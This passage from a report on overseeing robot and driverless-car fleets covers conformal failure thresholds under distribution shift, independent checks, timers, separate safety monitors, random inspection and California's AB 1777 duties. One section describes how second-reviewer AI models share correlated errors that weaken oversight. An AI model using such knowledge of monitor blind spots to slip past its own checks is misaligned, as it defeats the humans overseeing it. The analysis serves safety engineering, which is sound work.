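An obvious fix is to treat unfamiliar predictions as dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The arm failed in 41 percent of runs without protection, 30 percent with an ordinary risk estimate, and 20 percent when the software also avoided movements whose results it couldn't predict reliably. But this extra caution also meant that the software overrode 38 percent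 of movements instead of 7, and the share of runs that ended without success or failure rose from 1 to 8 percent.

In a fleet, extra caution like this would mean more requests for the same staff. It also relies on disagreement among networks to detect what is unfamiliar, so it could miss a slippery floor for the reason Khan and Šiljak found.

### Dangers that nobody listed

Fleet-DAgger's constraint signal detects only the violations that someone has defined, though it seems the safest of the three because it involves no prediction. In the block-pushing test, a violation meant that the cube had hit the edge of the workspace or entered a corner the arm couldn't reach. The signal would have stayed at zero if an arm had knocked over a nearby cup.

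Seo and colleagues show that software can miss a danger that is missing from its training data. In a simple simulation, a car had to avoid two areas, but the training data never showed it entering one of them. When the software predicted a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place on the other side, so the software could not mark the route as dangerous.

In a separate test, the software learned from 1,000 safe drives that never entered the forbidden area, and treated anything too unfamiliar as a failure. It classified safe and unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94 percent. This worked because the car had never been in the dangerous area, so it would not work for a danger in a familiar place. On the block task, learning only from successful runs left the failure rate at 28 percent, close to the rate with the ordinary risk estimate.

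Genie Centurion calls for help only when a step isn't finished in time. Wang and colleagues chose this rule over a list of failures because, they argue, robots fail in too many ways, which change as training proceeds, while the definition of success stays clear. The rule catches many failures that nobody foresaw, as long as they stop the robot from finishing in time. One test task was heating food in a microwave. A robot that heated a bowl with a metal spoon in it could complete every step on time, so the system would not call for help.

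### Why a calibrated threshold loses its guarantee

Developers set a conformal threshold by ranking the scores of past successful runs. The threshold limits false alarms to a chosen rate, such as 5 percent. This guarantee requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of scores.

Suppose a developer calibrates a delivery robot on 99 summer runs. In winter, its wheels slip and its battery weakens, so nearly every run scores higher than the summer ones, and false alarms might rise from 5 to 30 percent. If the winter scores were lower, false alarms would become rarer and the guarantee would appear to hold, but failures could fall below the threshold. This happened on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, where the alarm rate fell to 2 percent, well within its limit.

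*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave also undermine the guarantee. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), updating the control policy can break it too, because the robots then behave differently. A fleet that learns from every rescue updates its policy constantly, and recalibrating after each update takes new runs. Li and colleagues left three monitors, including SAFE, out of their real-robot comparison because calibration on 20 runs was too unstable.

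The loss has a mathematical limit. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies it to a quadcopter, with a warning region that should contain a chosen share of future errors:

share of errors covered ≥ promised share − distance between old and new errors

The distance is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. If the region is meant to cover 95 percent of errors and the distance is 20 points, coverage could fall to 75 percent. A change that barely affects the errors, such as starting further from the obstacles, lowers coverage only slightly. But the company can't calculate the distance without examples of the new errors.

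In practice the loss can be far larger. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined models whose data changed with COVID-19. Their prediction sets were supposed to contain the right answer 90 percent of the time. They did so 84 to 100 percent of the time during validation, but 12 to 100 percent of the time after the change.

Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as results come in. A simple version for false alarms is

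new threshold = old threshold + step size × (F − 0.05)

where F is 1 if a successful run set off the alarm and 0 if it didn't. Each false alarm raises the threshold, and each quiet success lowers it by a nineteenth as much, so the two balance when one successful run in 20 sets off the alarm. This needs no assumption about how conditions change. It restores only the long-run average, though, and it needs to know how each run ended. It also does nothing for missed alarms. If wear raises the scores of good runs, the threshold will climb with them, and some failures that used to set off the alarm may no longer do so. In the COVID-19 study, an adaptive method restored the average coverage, but its predictions became much less informative.

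Weighted methods make the correction in advance. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration runs were on wet ground, and half of the new runs will be. The developer counts each wet run 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 times and each dry run 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56 times, then finds the threshold as before. This can restore the guarantee if the weights are right and wet runs still behave as they used to, but it requires some wet runs in the calibration data. The ratios are also unusually easy to calculate in this example. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that they are hard to estimate in high-dimensional spaces. A robot's camera images are one example.

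### Requests that never get a label

Retraining a ranking model on recent requests seems to handle changing conditions better than adjusting a threshold, but it requires labels that show which requests were dangerous. A company is least likely to have those labels for the requests its software ranked too low.

A request marked urgent gets a person's full attention, and that person can record what was wrong. A routine request may get a few seconds of attention half an hour later, or none, because the robot has already moved on. If nobody reports harm, the company will probably store the request as routine. The next version of the software then learns that similar requests are safe and ranks them even lower.

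Fleet-DAgger's policy has a related gap because it learns corrections only from robots that a person has steered. Its risk estimate is less limited because the simulator reports every constraint violation, whether or not anyone was watching, but a company has no such simulator for its streets.

The rescue predictor in HELP shows how the wrong label can arise. Zhai and colleagues took their examples of robots needing help from moments when the person on the floor called for a rescue, and their examples of robots not needing help from normal autonomous runs. If that person was busy resetting one robot while another got into trouble, the second robot's images could be labeled as normal. The person does at least watch the robots directly, without waiting for the predictor to flag one. If a company removed that person to save money, almost all its new examples of danger would come from cases the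 predictor had already flagged.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* largely avoids the problem because operators mark every run as a success or a failure. This takes little extra effort, since they have to reset the workspace anyway. But like the labels used to train failure detectors, these labels record whether the robot did its task, not whether it put anyone in danger. Delivery robots in a city also don't each have someone beside them to label their runs.

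### A falling catch rate on an unchanged dashboard

In an invented example, delivery robots send 10,000 requests a day, of which 60 are dangerous. The triage software marks 300 requests as urgent, including 57 of the dangerous ones (95 percent). Staff answer these 300 quickly and record which were dangerous, but they seldom look closely at the rest.

Then roadworks send lorries down several side streets, close to the kerbs where robots wait. Each day, 35 requests that would have been harmless before now come from robots in danger. The robots don't detect the lorries as a threat, so they send the same messages as before, and the software still ranks the requests as routine.

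| Each day | Before the roadworks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests marked urgent | 300 | 300 |
| Urgent requests that staff found dangerous | 57 | 57 |
| Catch rate on last year's test requests | 95% | 95% |
| Dangerous requests ranked as routine | 3 | 38 |
| True catch rate | 57 ÷ 60 = 95% | 57 ÷ 95 = 60% |

The dashboard shows the first four rows, and none of them has changed. The company can't calculate the last two without reviewing routine requests, for instance by auditing a random sample. All 38 cases are in the log, but nobody has read them with the lorries in mind.

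Retraining makes the problem worse. After 30 days, the log contains 1,050 dangerous requests from the side streets, nearly all labelled routine. A model trained on them will fit those labels well and may score even better in the company's tests.

Injuries would eventually reveal the problem, but slowly. If one neglected danger in 1,000 injures somebody, the company could expect an injury about every 333 days before the roadworks and every 26 days after. It could easily dismiss the first injury as bad luck, and by the time a second or third made that hard to believe, the software might have been retrained twice more on the wrong labels.

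## Checks that do not depend on the robot's own report

Every number on the dashboard in the roadworks example came from the robots' requests or from staff who followed the software's ranking, so the dashboard didn't change. To find the dangers missing from it, a company needs other sources of information, such as timers, separate monitors, compulsory stops, second reviewers, random inspections or fleet-wide statistics.

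Outsiders mostly don't know which of these checks the companies use. Aurora told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that the details of its remote assistance were "highly sensitive proprietary commercial information".

### What independence is worth

Suppose two checks each miss 10 percent of dangers. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses

0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent.

Now suppose a fifth of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats both, such as fog. Both checks miss those dangers, which are 2 percent of the total. Each also misses another 8 percent for reasons of its own, so the pair misses

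0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 2.6 percent.

The fog now accounts for about three quarters of the pair's misses. If engineers halved the other misses, the total would fall only to about 2.2 percent.

Glass bus shelter walls were the common cause of two delivery robot crashes in Chicago in March 2026. On 22 March, a Serve Robotics robot drove through the glass wall of a shelter. Serve said all three of the robot's sensor systems had missed the glass at the same time, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026). Two days later, a Coco robot broke the glass of another shelter.

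Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, calls its design a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which the other sensors usually catch what one misses, and says the triple failure was unusual (GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026)). A triple failure would be very unusual if the sensors failed independently, but clean glass lets light through, so any sensor that relies on light has difficulty detecting it. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that winter dirt makes shelter glass easier to detect and that rain can make it transparent again.

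A made-up example shows how much one such material can matter. Three sensors each miss 10 percent of obstacles overall. One obstacle in 100 is clean glass, which each sensor misses 90 percent of the time, so each misses about 9.2 percent of everything else. The share of obstacles that all three miss is

clean glass: 0.01 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 percent

everything else: 0.99 × 0.092³ ≈ 0.08 percent.

In total, all three sensors fail together in about 0.8 percent of cases, eight times the 0.1 percent expected if their failures were independent. Nine in ten of these triple failures involve glass. An engineer who tested each sensor separately would measure a 10 percent failure rate for each and have no reason to expect so many joint failures.

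In the Coco crash, both the robot's sensors and a remote operator missed the glass. Carl Hansen of Coco said that muted light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and that the operator had decided to go around a post and through the shelter. The operator presumably saw the street through the robot's cameras, so the human check had the same weakness as the sensors.

Both companies responded with measures that don't require anyone to see the glass. Serve's robots now slow down near bus shelters, and Coco has told its operators never to drive through one, even when the way looks clear. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor, because sound does not pass through glass. Any of these would probably help more than a fourth sensor of the same kind.

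Different kinds of sensor on the same robot can still fail from a shared cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays sensor data before the car combines them, and calibration errors that shift objects' apparent positions while every sensor seems to be working.

### Timers

If each robot sends a short message every second, a timer at the operations centre can raise an alarm when a robot's messages stop. The alarm works even if the robot has lost all power, which may be what happened on the railway crossing in Miami.

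A fleet of 3,000 robots, each sending one message per second for ten hours a day, would send 108 million messages daily. If 1 percent were lost at random, an alarm set to go off after three missing messages in a row would give about 100 false alarms a day. An alarm set to five would give about one every three months, but would take two seconds longer to go off. Real losses are clustered, because a robot in an underpass loses a minute of messages at once.

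This timer doesn't catch a silent failure in which the link still works. The centre also needs a second timer that checks progress, which might go off when a robot has moved less than five metres in two minutes. The robot's position doesn't depend on how its software interprets the scene, so this timer would work even if the robot had mistaken a railway crossing for a pavement. On a crossing, the time limit could be a few seconds.

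A progress timer misses anything that goes wrong while the robot is moving. It would not have flagged the Waymos in closed freeway lanes or the car that passed the school bus in Austin, because they kept moving. The timer also goes off when the robot is right to stand still. During the San Francisco blackout, a two-minute limit would have produced roughly 1,600 alarms, nearly all of them for cars that later drove on by themselves.

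### A separate monitor that can stop the robot

Many monitors for learned robots use the same inputs as the robot. The monitor in *WAtcher* (2026), built for a robot arm, uses the same three camera views as the policy it checks, so a smeared lens could cause errors in both.

In its safety framework, Zoox (2026) describes a robotaxi collision checker that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether the car's planned path is safe. According to The Next Web (2026), the checker can veto the path. Zoox doesn't say whether the checker has its own sensors or only its own software, and it gives no figures for how often the checker intervenes or is wrong.

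Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain in more detail how such a monitor can work. A complex learned program drives the car, and a much simpler one, which engineers can verify mathematically, watches for obstacles that the first has missed. The simple program groups the points from a lidar into objects. It establishes only that something is there, not what it is. In return, it is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

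y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the settings.

Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. At 20 metres, the monitor is certain to detect anything at least half a metre tall. It is certain to detect a person lying on the road, perhaps 25 centimetres high, only within 7.5 metres. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the highest speed from which it can stop within a distance d is √(2 × 6 × d), ignoring any reaction time. That is about 35 mph for 20 metres but only 21 mph for 7.5 metres, so the car must drive slowly for the guarantee to cover people lying on the road.

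This monitor doesn't use labels, so it would suit a car that has mislabelled an obstacle or lost track of it. It would not have helped much with the closed freeway lanes, because the lane looks empty until the car reaches the workers. Lidar also detects clean glass poorly.

Such a monitor can stop the car unnecessarily. In the design that Bansal and colleagues started from, the monitor's only response was a full stop, which made the car drive badly even when the learned software had made no mistake. In the new version, the monitor first reports the broken limit to the planning software, and the car stops only if the software can't find another path that passes the check. The monitor is also allowed to use the learned software's estimate of where the lanes are, which safety standards normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues set out conditions under which this preserves the guarantee, but the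 two programs then share an input.

Needless braking can hurt people. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions in which their software braked hard. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. NHTSA doesn't attribute the braking to the separate collision checker, but any monitor that can apply the brakes could cause the same kind of crash.

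A humanoid that freezes in mid-stride falls over, so stopping can itself be dangerous. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains one network to bring the robot to rest and another to estimate whether a safe stop is still possible. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that, with a strict threshold, its monitor identified more than 99 percent of the states from which a stop would be unsafe. On a real Unitree G1, however, the monitor recognised only 70 percent of the safe states, so it would often intervene unnecessarily.

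### A hold after every impact

A mandatory hold after any collision would have kept Cruise's car from moving again. An acceleration sensor or a microphone can trigger the hold without identifying what the car has hit.

A European Union rule of this kind requires a fully automated vehicle to aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition after an accident. The vehicle may not resume normal operation until a check by either an operator or the driving system itself confirms that it is safe to do so. A car that doesn't detect the person underneath it could therefore pass its own check. The manoeuvre that leads to the minimal risk condition is also supposed to end in the safest possible place, which a designer could read as permission to pull over first.

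Holds should take little staff time, because impacts are rare. If a fleet drives a million miles a week and registers one impact every 20,000 miles, potholes included, staff have 50 holds to clear. At three minutes each, that takes two and a half hours a week. However, a hold can only prevent further harm after an impact.

### A second reviewer for high-stakes answers

A second reviewer would have been useful in Austin, where a car drove past a loading school bus because one person answered "no." Zoox says its risk estimate includes mistakes by its remote staff. A company that does this can also calculate how much a second reviewer would reduce the risk.

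The second reviewer could be a person or a model. A model is faster and cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the first one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two reviewers both accept something false:

shared misses = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated. For two reviewers that each miss 10 percent, this comes to 1 percent plus r times 9 percent.

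The researchers measured r for 15 language models by reading the models' internal features as they judged true and false statements. It averaged 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In an older test of image-recognition networks, reported in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* by Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), r was higher, at about 0.6 even between networks with different designs and separate training data. The table applies these values to reviewers that each miss 10 percent.

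| Pair of reviewers | Correlation | Dangers both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 1.0% |
| A fifth of misses share a cause | 0.18 | 2.6% |
| Language models from different families | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Language models from one family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Separately trained image networks | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 10% |

A second model trained on similar data isn't independent, though it is usually better than nothing. Choosing one from another developer helps little. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, it reduced shared errors from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the models, but raised them from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. Accuracy matters more than who built the models. Two models from one family that each miss 5 percent would together miss about 2 percent, which is better than two from different families that each miss 10 percent.

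A second copy of the same model adds very little as a check on the first. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two AI agents failed together on 36.3 percent of missions, compared with the 14.6 percent expected if their failures were unrelated. Those figures imply that each agent failed on about 38 percent of missions, so nearly all of their failures were shared. One agent had handed its work to the other, which could explain part of the overlap, but a pair with no contact also tended to fail together.

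Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also had more similar errors. Adding reviewers doesn't help in proportion to their number either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a result in which a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

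People's errors seem to be less correlated than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from judging a school bus in a video, so the numbers won't carry over, but they support using a person to check the few answers where a mistake could kill someone.

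The second reviewer should answer before seeing the machine's verdict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that someone who reads the verdict first is no longer independent of it. The second reviewer also needs different evidence, because even a varied group of reviewers fails together if they all receive the same faulty input, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues. In Austin, that evidence could have come from another camera or from waiting for the traffic to clear.

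Gorbett and colleagues also offer a simple test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The company asks a model two opposite questions separately, such as whether a stop arm is out and whether it is folded. A model that answers yes to both must have made a mistake. After the models' general bias towards "yes" was removed, the test exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. In the rest, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which no test for contradictions can detect.

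### Looking at robots that have not asked for help

In random inspection, a person looks through the cameras of robots picked at random, whether or not they have sent a request. This inspection can therefore find silent failures of any kind, including ones no engineer has thought of.

Proving that such failures are rare takes a lot of looking. If silent failures happen once in 10,000 robot-hours, the chance of watching 30,000 hours without meeting one is

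e^(−30,000 ÷ 10,000) = e⁻³ ≈ 5 percent.

After watching 30,000 hours of work without finding a silent failure, the company can be 95 percent sure that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours. Gottschalk and colleagues give the general rule that, at 95 percent confidence, the number of failure-free hours needed is about 3 divided by the rate. One person watching one robot at a time would need 15 years of full-time work to cover 30,000 hours. A fleet of 3,000 robots working ten hours a day covers the same number of hours in a day and, at one silent failure per 10,000 hours, has about three of them daily.

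Common faults are much easier to find than rare ones. If a fault occurs on average once in 100 hours, 300 hours of observation have a 95 percent chance of including it, but only a 3 percent chance of including a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours. Inspection is therefore likely to reveal that robots running a new software version often block wheelchair ramps, but will probably miss that they occasionally drive past a flagman.

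Faults that last are also easier to find, because a glance is enough. Suppose a robot gets stuck once in 10,000 hours and stays stuck for six minutes. At any moment, one robot in 100,000 is stuck, so 300,000 clean glances would give the same 95 percent confidence. At ten seconds each, they take about 830 hours instead of 30,000. Glances would not shorten the checking for a car that passes a school bus, because the danger is over in seconds.

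All of this assumes that the inspector recognises every failure on sight. An inspector who recognises 80 percent of failures needs 37,500 hours. The Coco crash also shows that a person can watch a robot the whole time and still make the wrong decision.

A company's inspectors will find more silent failures if some of them watch places where failures are likely, such as roadworks and railway crossings. If half of all silent failures happen in 1 percent of the robots' hours, inspectors watching those hours will find, on average, 50 times as many failures per hour as inspectors watching hours chosen at random. The company also needs some purely random checks, because the list of likely places comes from past failures, and random checks let inspectors find places missing from it.

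Random sampling also works on requests the software has ranked as routine. In the roadworks example, the number of dangerous requests among the 9,700 ranked as routine rose from 3 a day to 38. A company that reread a random 200 of them a day would have found about one dangerous request every 16 days before the roadworks and five or six a week afterwards. It would have known within a week or two that something had changed.

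### Watching the whole fleet

Operators can use fleet statistics to compare the number of requests of each type with the number expected for that place and time. A sudden rise may mean that a hazard has appeared or that a backlog is about to form, as in the blackout. A fall is easier to overlook because it looks like good news. If requests about construction zones drop after a software update, the cars might be handling the zones better or might no longer recognise them, and somebody has to look at the cars to find out which.

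Here too, changes in common events are easier to detect. A count that averages N varies by about √N from chance alone, and a usual threshold for an alarm is three times that. If a type of request arrives 900 times a day, the threshold is 90, so a 10 percent fall reaches it within a day. A type that arrives nine times a day would need 100 days to show the same fall. Real counts also vary with the weather, holidays and school terms, which makes small changes even harder to detect. This method also can't detect a danger that doesn't change the counts, like the lorries in the roadworks example.

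The company can count things other than requests. In late August 2026, a deployment error sent several Coco robots in Chicago along new routes at the same time as they left their station, and they clustered and clogged the pavement (ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026)). Each robot may have been working normally, so monitoring them individually might have found nothing, but a count of robots per street would have shown the problem immediately.

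The strongest response to poor safety numbers is to stop the fleet. Zoox says it may restrict, pause or ground its operations if events reveal a risk above an acceptable level. In May 2025, after one of its robotaxis started to move with a fallen scooter rider beside it, Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles. It resumed only after it finished updating the software on 21 May, 13 days after the incident. Zoox was right to act on a single event rather than wait for a statistically convincing number.

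### Who answers the extra alarms

Every check described here can be wrong, and someone has to deal with the errors. Koopman notes that the more cautiously a robot asks for help, the larger the surge of staff a company may need. Two checks also raise more false alarms than one. The table assumes that each check misses 10 percent of dangers and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless situations, and that their errors are independent.

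| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangers missed | Harmless situations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 5% |
| Either of two checks | 1% | 9.75% |
| Only if both checks agree | 19% | 0.25% |

Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 situations a day, ten of them dangerous. Adding a second check and acting when either one raises an alarm catches about one more danger a day and produces about 475 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes 20 seconds to dismiss, staff spend over two and a half hours for each additional danger caught. That is worthwhile to protect a child in front of a bus but not to prevent a late delivery, so a company should act on either check where people could die and require both to agree elsewhere.

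The objection is stronger than this arithmetic suggests, because the same few people may be doing everything. Timers, second reviews and inspections all use staff time, and if that time comes from the people who answer requests, a surge in requests makes all three checks fail at once. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that Waymo concluded after the blackout that a car should sometimes "trust its opinion and proceed" without an answer. That is sensible at a dark traffic light, but a car at a school bus should stay where it is if it gets no second opinion.

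A hold or a separate monitor makes the robot safer before anyone answers, even though the stopped robot then joins the queue. But a late inspection causes no immediate problem, so a busy manager will be tempted to cancel inspections first. Giving the job to a few people who are not assigned to answer requests would protect it. They could also read a sample of the alarms from the other checks and find the ones that are nearly always false. Turning those off would save the rest of the staff some time.

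## Phone lines, deadlines and other duties the law places on operators

A busy manager can cancel the company's own inspections but has no such control over a police officer or firefighter standing next to one of its cars. Since 1 July 2026, a California law called AB 1777 has given these officials a quick way to reach someone who can control the car. AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) reproduces the statute. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules in April and summarised them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

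### What AB 1777 requires

A company that runs vehicles with no human operator on board must keep a phone line open for emergency officials whenever one of those vehicles is on a public road. A person must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device that lets an official beside it reach a person within the same time. Whoever answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. Heavy trucks need the phone line but not the voice device.

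Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which names a place that the company's cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. The deadline doesn't apply to when the cars leave, so a company could meet it while a stalled car stays where it is.

A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The officer is also judging urgency, but does so after watching the car from outside.

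### What someone at the scene can add

The phone line lets people report dangers that neither the car nor the triage software has recognised, because callers don't depend on the car's sensors. After the Cruise crash, rescuers asked the remote assistants to keep the car still, although its software had never recognised that a woman was underneath. In the San Francisco blackout, a firefighter could see that a car was blocking a fire engine, but the car had requested help only with a dark traffic light.

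The law reserves the line for officials, including emergency dispatchers. A member of the public, like the delivery driver who reportedly called about the robot on the Miami railway tracks, would have to call 911 and rely on the dispatcher to call the company, which adds a step when time may be short. But a line open to everyone would fill up with complaints about parking and lost phones, and the company would struggle to answer within 30 seconds.

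A call also works only if the danger lasts long enough. A car at 55 mph travels nearly half a mile in 30 seconds, so an officer can't stop it by phone once it is driving into a closed freeway lane, but a call could protect the workers from the next car. A geofencing message would do this better, but the statute defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which seems to rule out planned roadworks.

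Several cars at one scene cause a different problem. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, described a crash at a freeway ramp where firefighters found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped near an overturned vehicle with injured people inside. The crew couldn't tell from outside whether the cars would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the patients. Reaching a person through each of six voice devices in turn could take three minutes in waiting time alone. An earlier draft of the DMV's rules required an exterior indicator showing that the car would remain stopped, but the department dropped this after the industry objected.

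### Which failures the duties address

| Duty | Silent failures | Slow answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phone line and voice device | Helps if an official notices the danger | Sets a limit for officials' calls only |
| Order to clear an area | Keeps cars away from a danger they might not recognise | Sets a limit for instructing the fleet |
| Notice of noncompliance | Records a mistake afterwards, if an officer saw it | No effect |
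| Continuous monitoring of every car | Helps only if the data reveal the problem | No effect |
| Reports on immobilised cars | Little effect | Records some long stops afterwards |

None of these duties governs how triage software ranks the cars' own requests. A company could answer every firefighter within 30 seconds even if its software ranked a car on railway tracks below one with a lost umbrella inside.

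Silent failures may go unnoticed even under AB 1777's monitoring duty, which seems to offer the best protection against them. The law requires a company to "continuously monitor the status of each autonomous vehicle", but it doesn't define status, and a car in a silent failure can look normal on a dashboard.

The law also sets no deadline for answering a car's request. This could make the 30-second rule harmful during a surge if the same people answer both the phone line and the cars. Suppose ten assistants each answer one request a minute, and the cars send nine a minute. If two assistants are on the phone to firefighters, the other eight fall behind by one request a minute, or 60 an hour. The company is obeying the law while its cars wait longer, and some of those cars will prompt more calls from firefighters. Separate staff for the phone line would avoid this.

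In a letter to the California DMV dated 18 December 2025, two days before the blackout, SFMTA pointed out that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote help without the company having to report it. The DMV revised its draft rules once more in January, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), but the adopted rules still don't require companies to report most of these waits.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in an active travel lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. That definition would have covered at most about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stops in the blackout, because after the others the car drove on by itself. The report on such a stop has to include how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, whether it was on rail tracks, and whether other immobilised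 cars from the same company were within 50 metres.

These duties don't apply to pavement robots or humanoids, because the statute and the DMV's definitions cover only automated motor vehicles on public roads. Extending the phone line to delivery robots would be easy, since police and firefighters also meet them on the street, and a railway's control room could use the same number. The line would help less with a humanoid in a kitchen, where an official is unlikely to be watching. There, the owner would need access to the line and a stop button that works without the robot's software.

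### Notices without fines

A notice of noncompliance carries no fine and, under AB 1777, creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. According to Land Line, a trucking magazine, critics complain that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to forward one. The DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit for breaking its rules, which partly answers the complaint. Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company anyway and that keeping score may be enough, though the score matters only if it has consequences.

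The score will probably be too low. SFMTA complained that the draft form relied on a written narrative instead of tick boxes, so an officer might have to return to the station to finish it. It also asked the DMV to make companies report citations from automatic cameras, but the adopted rules require an officer who "observes" the violation. In Austin, cameras on school buses produced most of the evidence, often with no officer present, so a similar set of violations in California might generate hardly any notices.

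### What has happened since July

Companies certify their own compliance with the 30-second rule. SFMTA wanted them to report each month how many calls they answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and how many took longer. The DMV's adopted rules require reports on collisions, immobilised cars and miles driven, but not on answering times. A fire department can time its own calls, but the rules give the public no way to compare how quickly companies answer.

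The evidence doesn't show that companies breached their AB 1777 duties during the Fourth of July traffic jam in San Francisco, three days after those duties began. KQED describes stalled cars and trapped buses but mentions no unanswered calls, and AB 1777 doesn't forbid a car to get stuck. The city may not have been able to use geofencing messages yet, because a company has 30 business days to set up the arrangement after an official asks for it. A request made on 1 July could have taken until mid-August. Mayor Lurie has since asked the state to require proof before deployment that a company's cars can cope with large crowds, which AB 1777 doesn't require.

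California's April rules let the DMV immediately restrict a company's roads, hours or fleet size if its cars pose an "imminent hazard". The department used the same phrase when it barred Waymo from freeways in November, so the order probably rests on that power. The order shows that the DMV will act on dangerous driving, but not how fast anyone answers the phone.

The voice device requirement may also face a challenge in court. The law firm Covington warns in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that it may intrude on federal regulation of vehicle design. The phone line requirement seems less open to challenge because the line isn't part of the car. If a court strikes down one part of the law, AB 1777 provides that the rest stays in force.

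### Texas and the federal regulator

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. The new rules require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). EMS1's summary mentions no deadline for answering a call. A plan can be more flexible than a deadline and can cover cases the law doesn't list, but a firefighter on hold can easily check whether an operator has met a 30-second limit. How well the Texas plans work will depend on what they must contain and whether anyone tests them.

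In July, the federal regulator, NHTSA, warned the industry that a driverless car unable to deal safely with first responders is a danger to the public (Leong, 2026, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*). The agency told companies to attend meetings by the end of the month and bring solutions. Emergency leaders from cities including San Francisco and Austin had told it that driverless fleets, and Waymo's in particular, seemed to be "backsliding".

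Those leaders mostly see the cars that cause trouble, so their impression can't establish that the failure rate is rising. They would also see more incidents if the fleet grew and the failure rate stayed constant. But the number of blocked streets matters more to a fire crew than the rate per mile, and the agency was right not to wait for better statistics. Its message is broader than California's law in one respect, because it concerns how the car behaves around an emergency and not just how soon a person answers.

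### The sleeping passengers

Emergency crews have also had the opposite problem of too many calls. In 2025, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a robotaxi on his way home from a birthday party and woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026). SFMTA had raised the same issue in its December letter, objecting that emergency responders shouldn't have to wake passengers who need no medical care. The letter didn't say how many such calls there had been.

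Remote staff presumably call 911 usually because a passenger doesn't get out or respond, and they can't tell from a camera whether the person is asleep or unconscious. Escalating whenever in doubt is a defensible rule.

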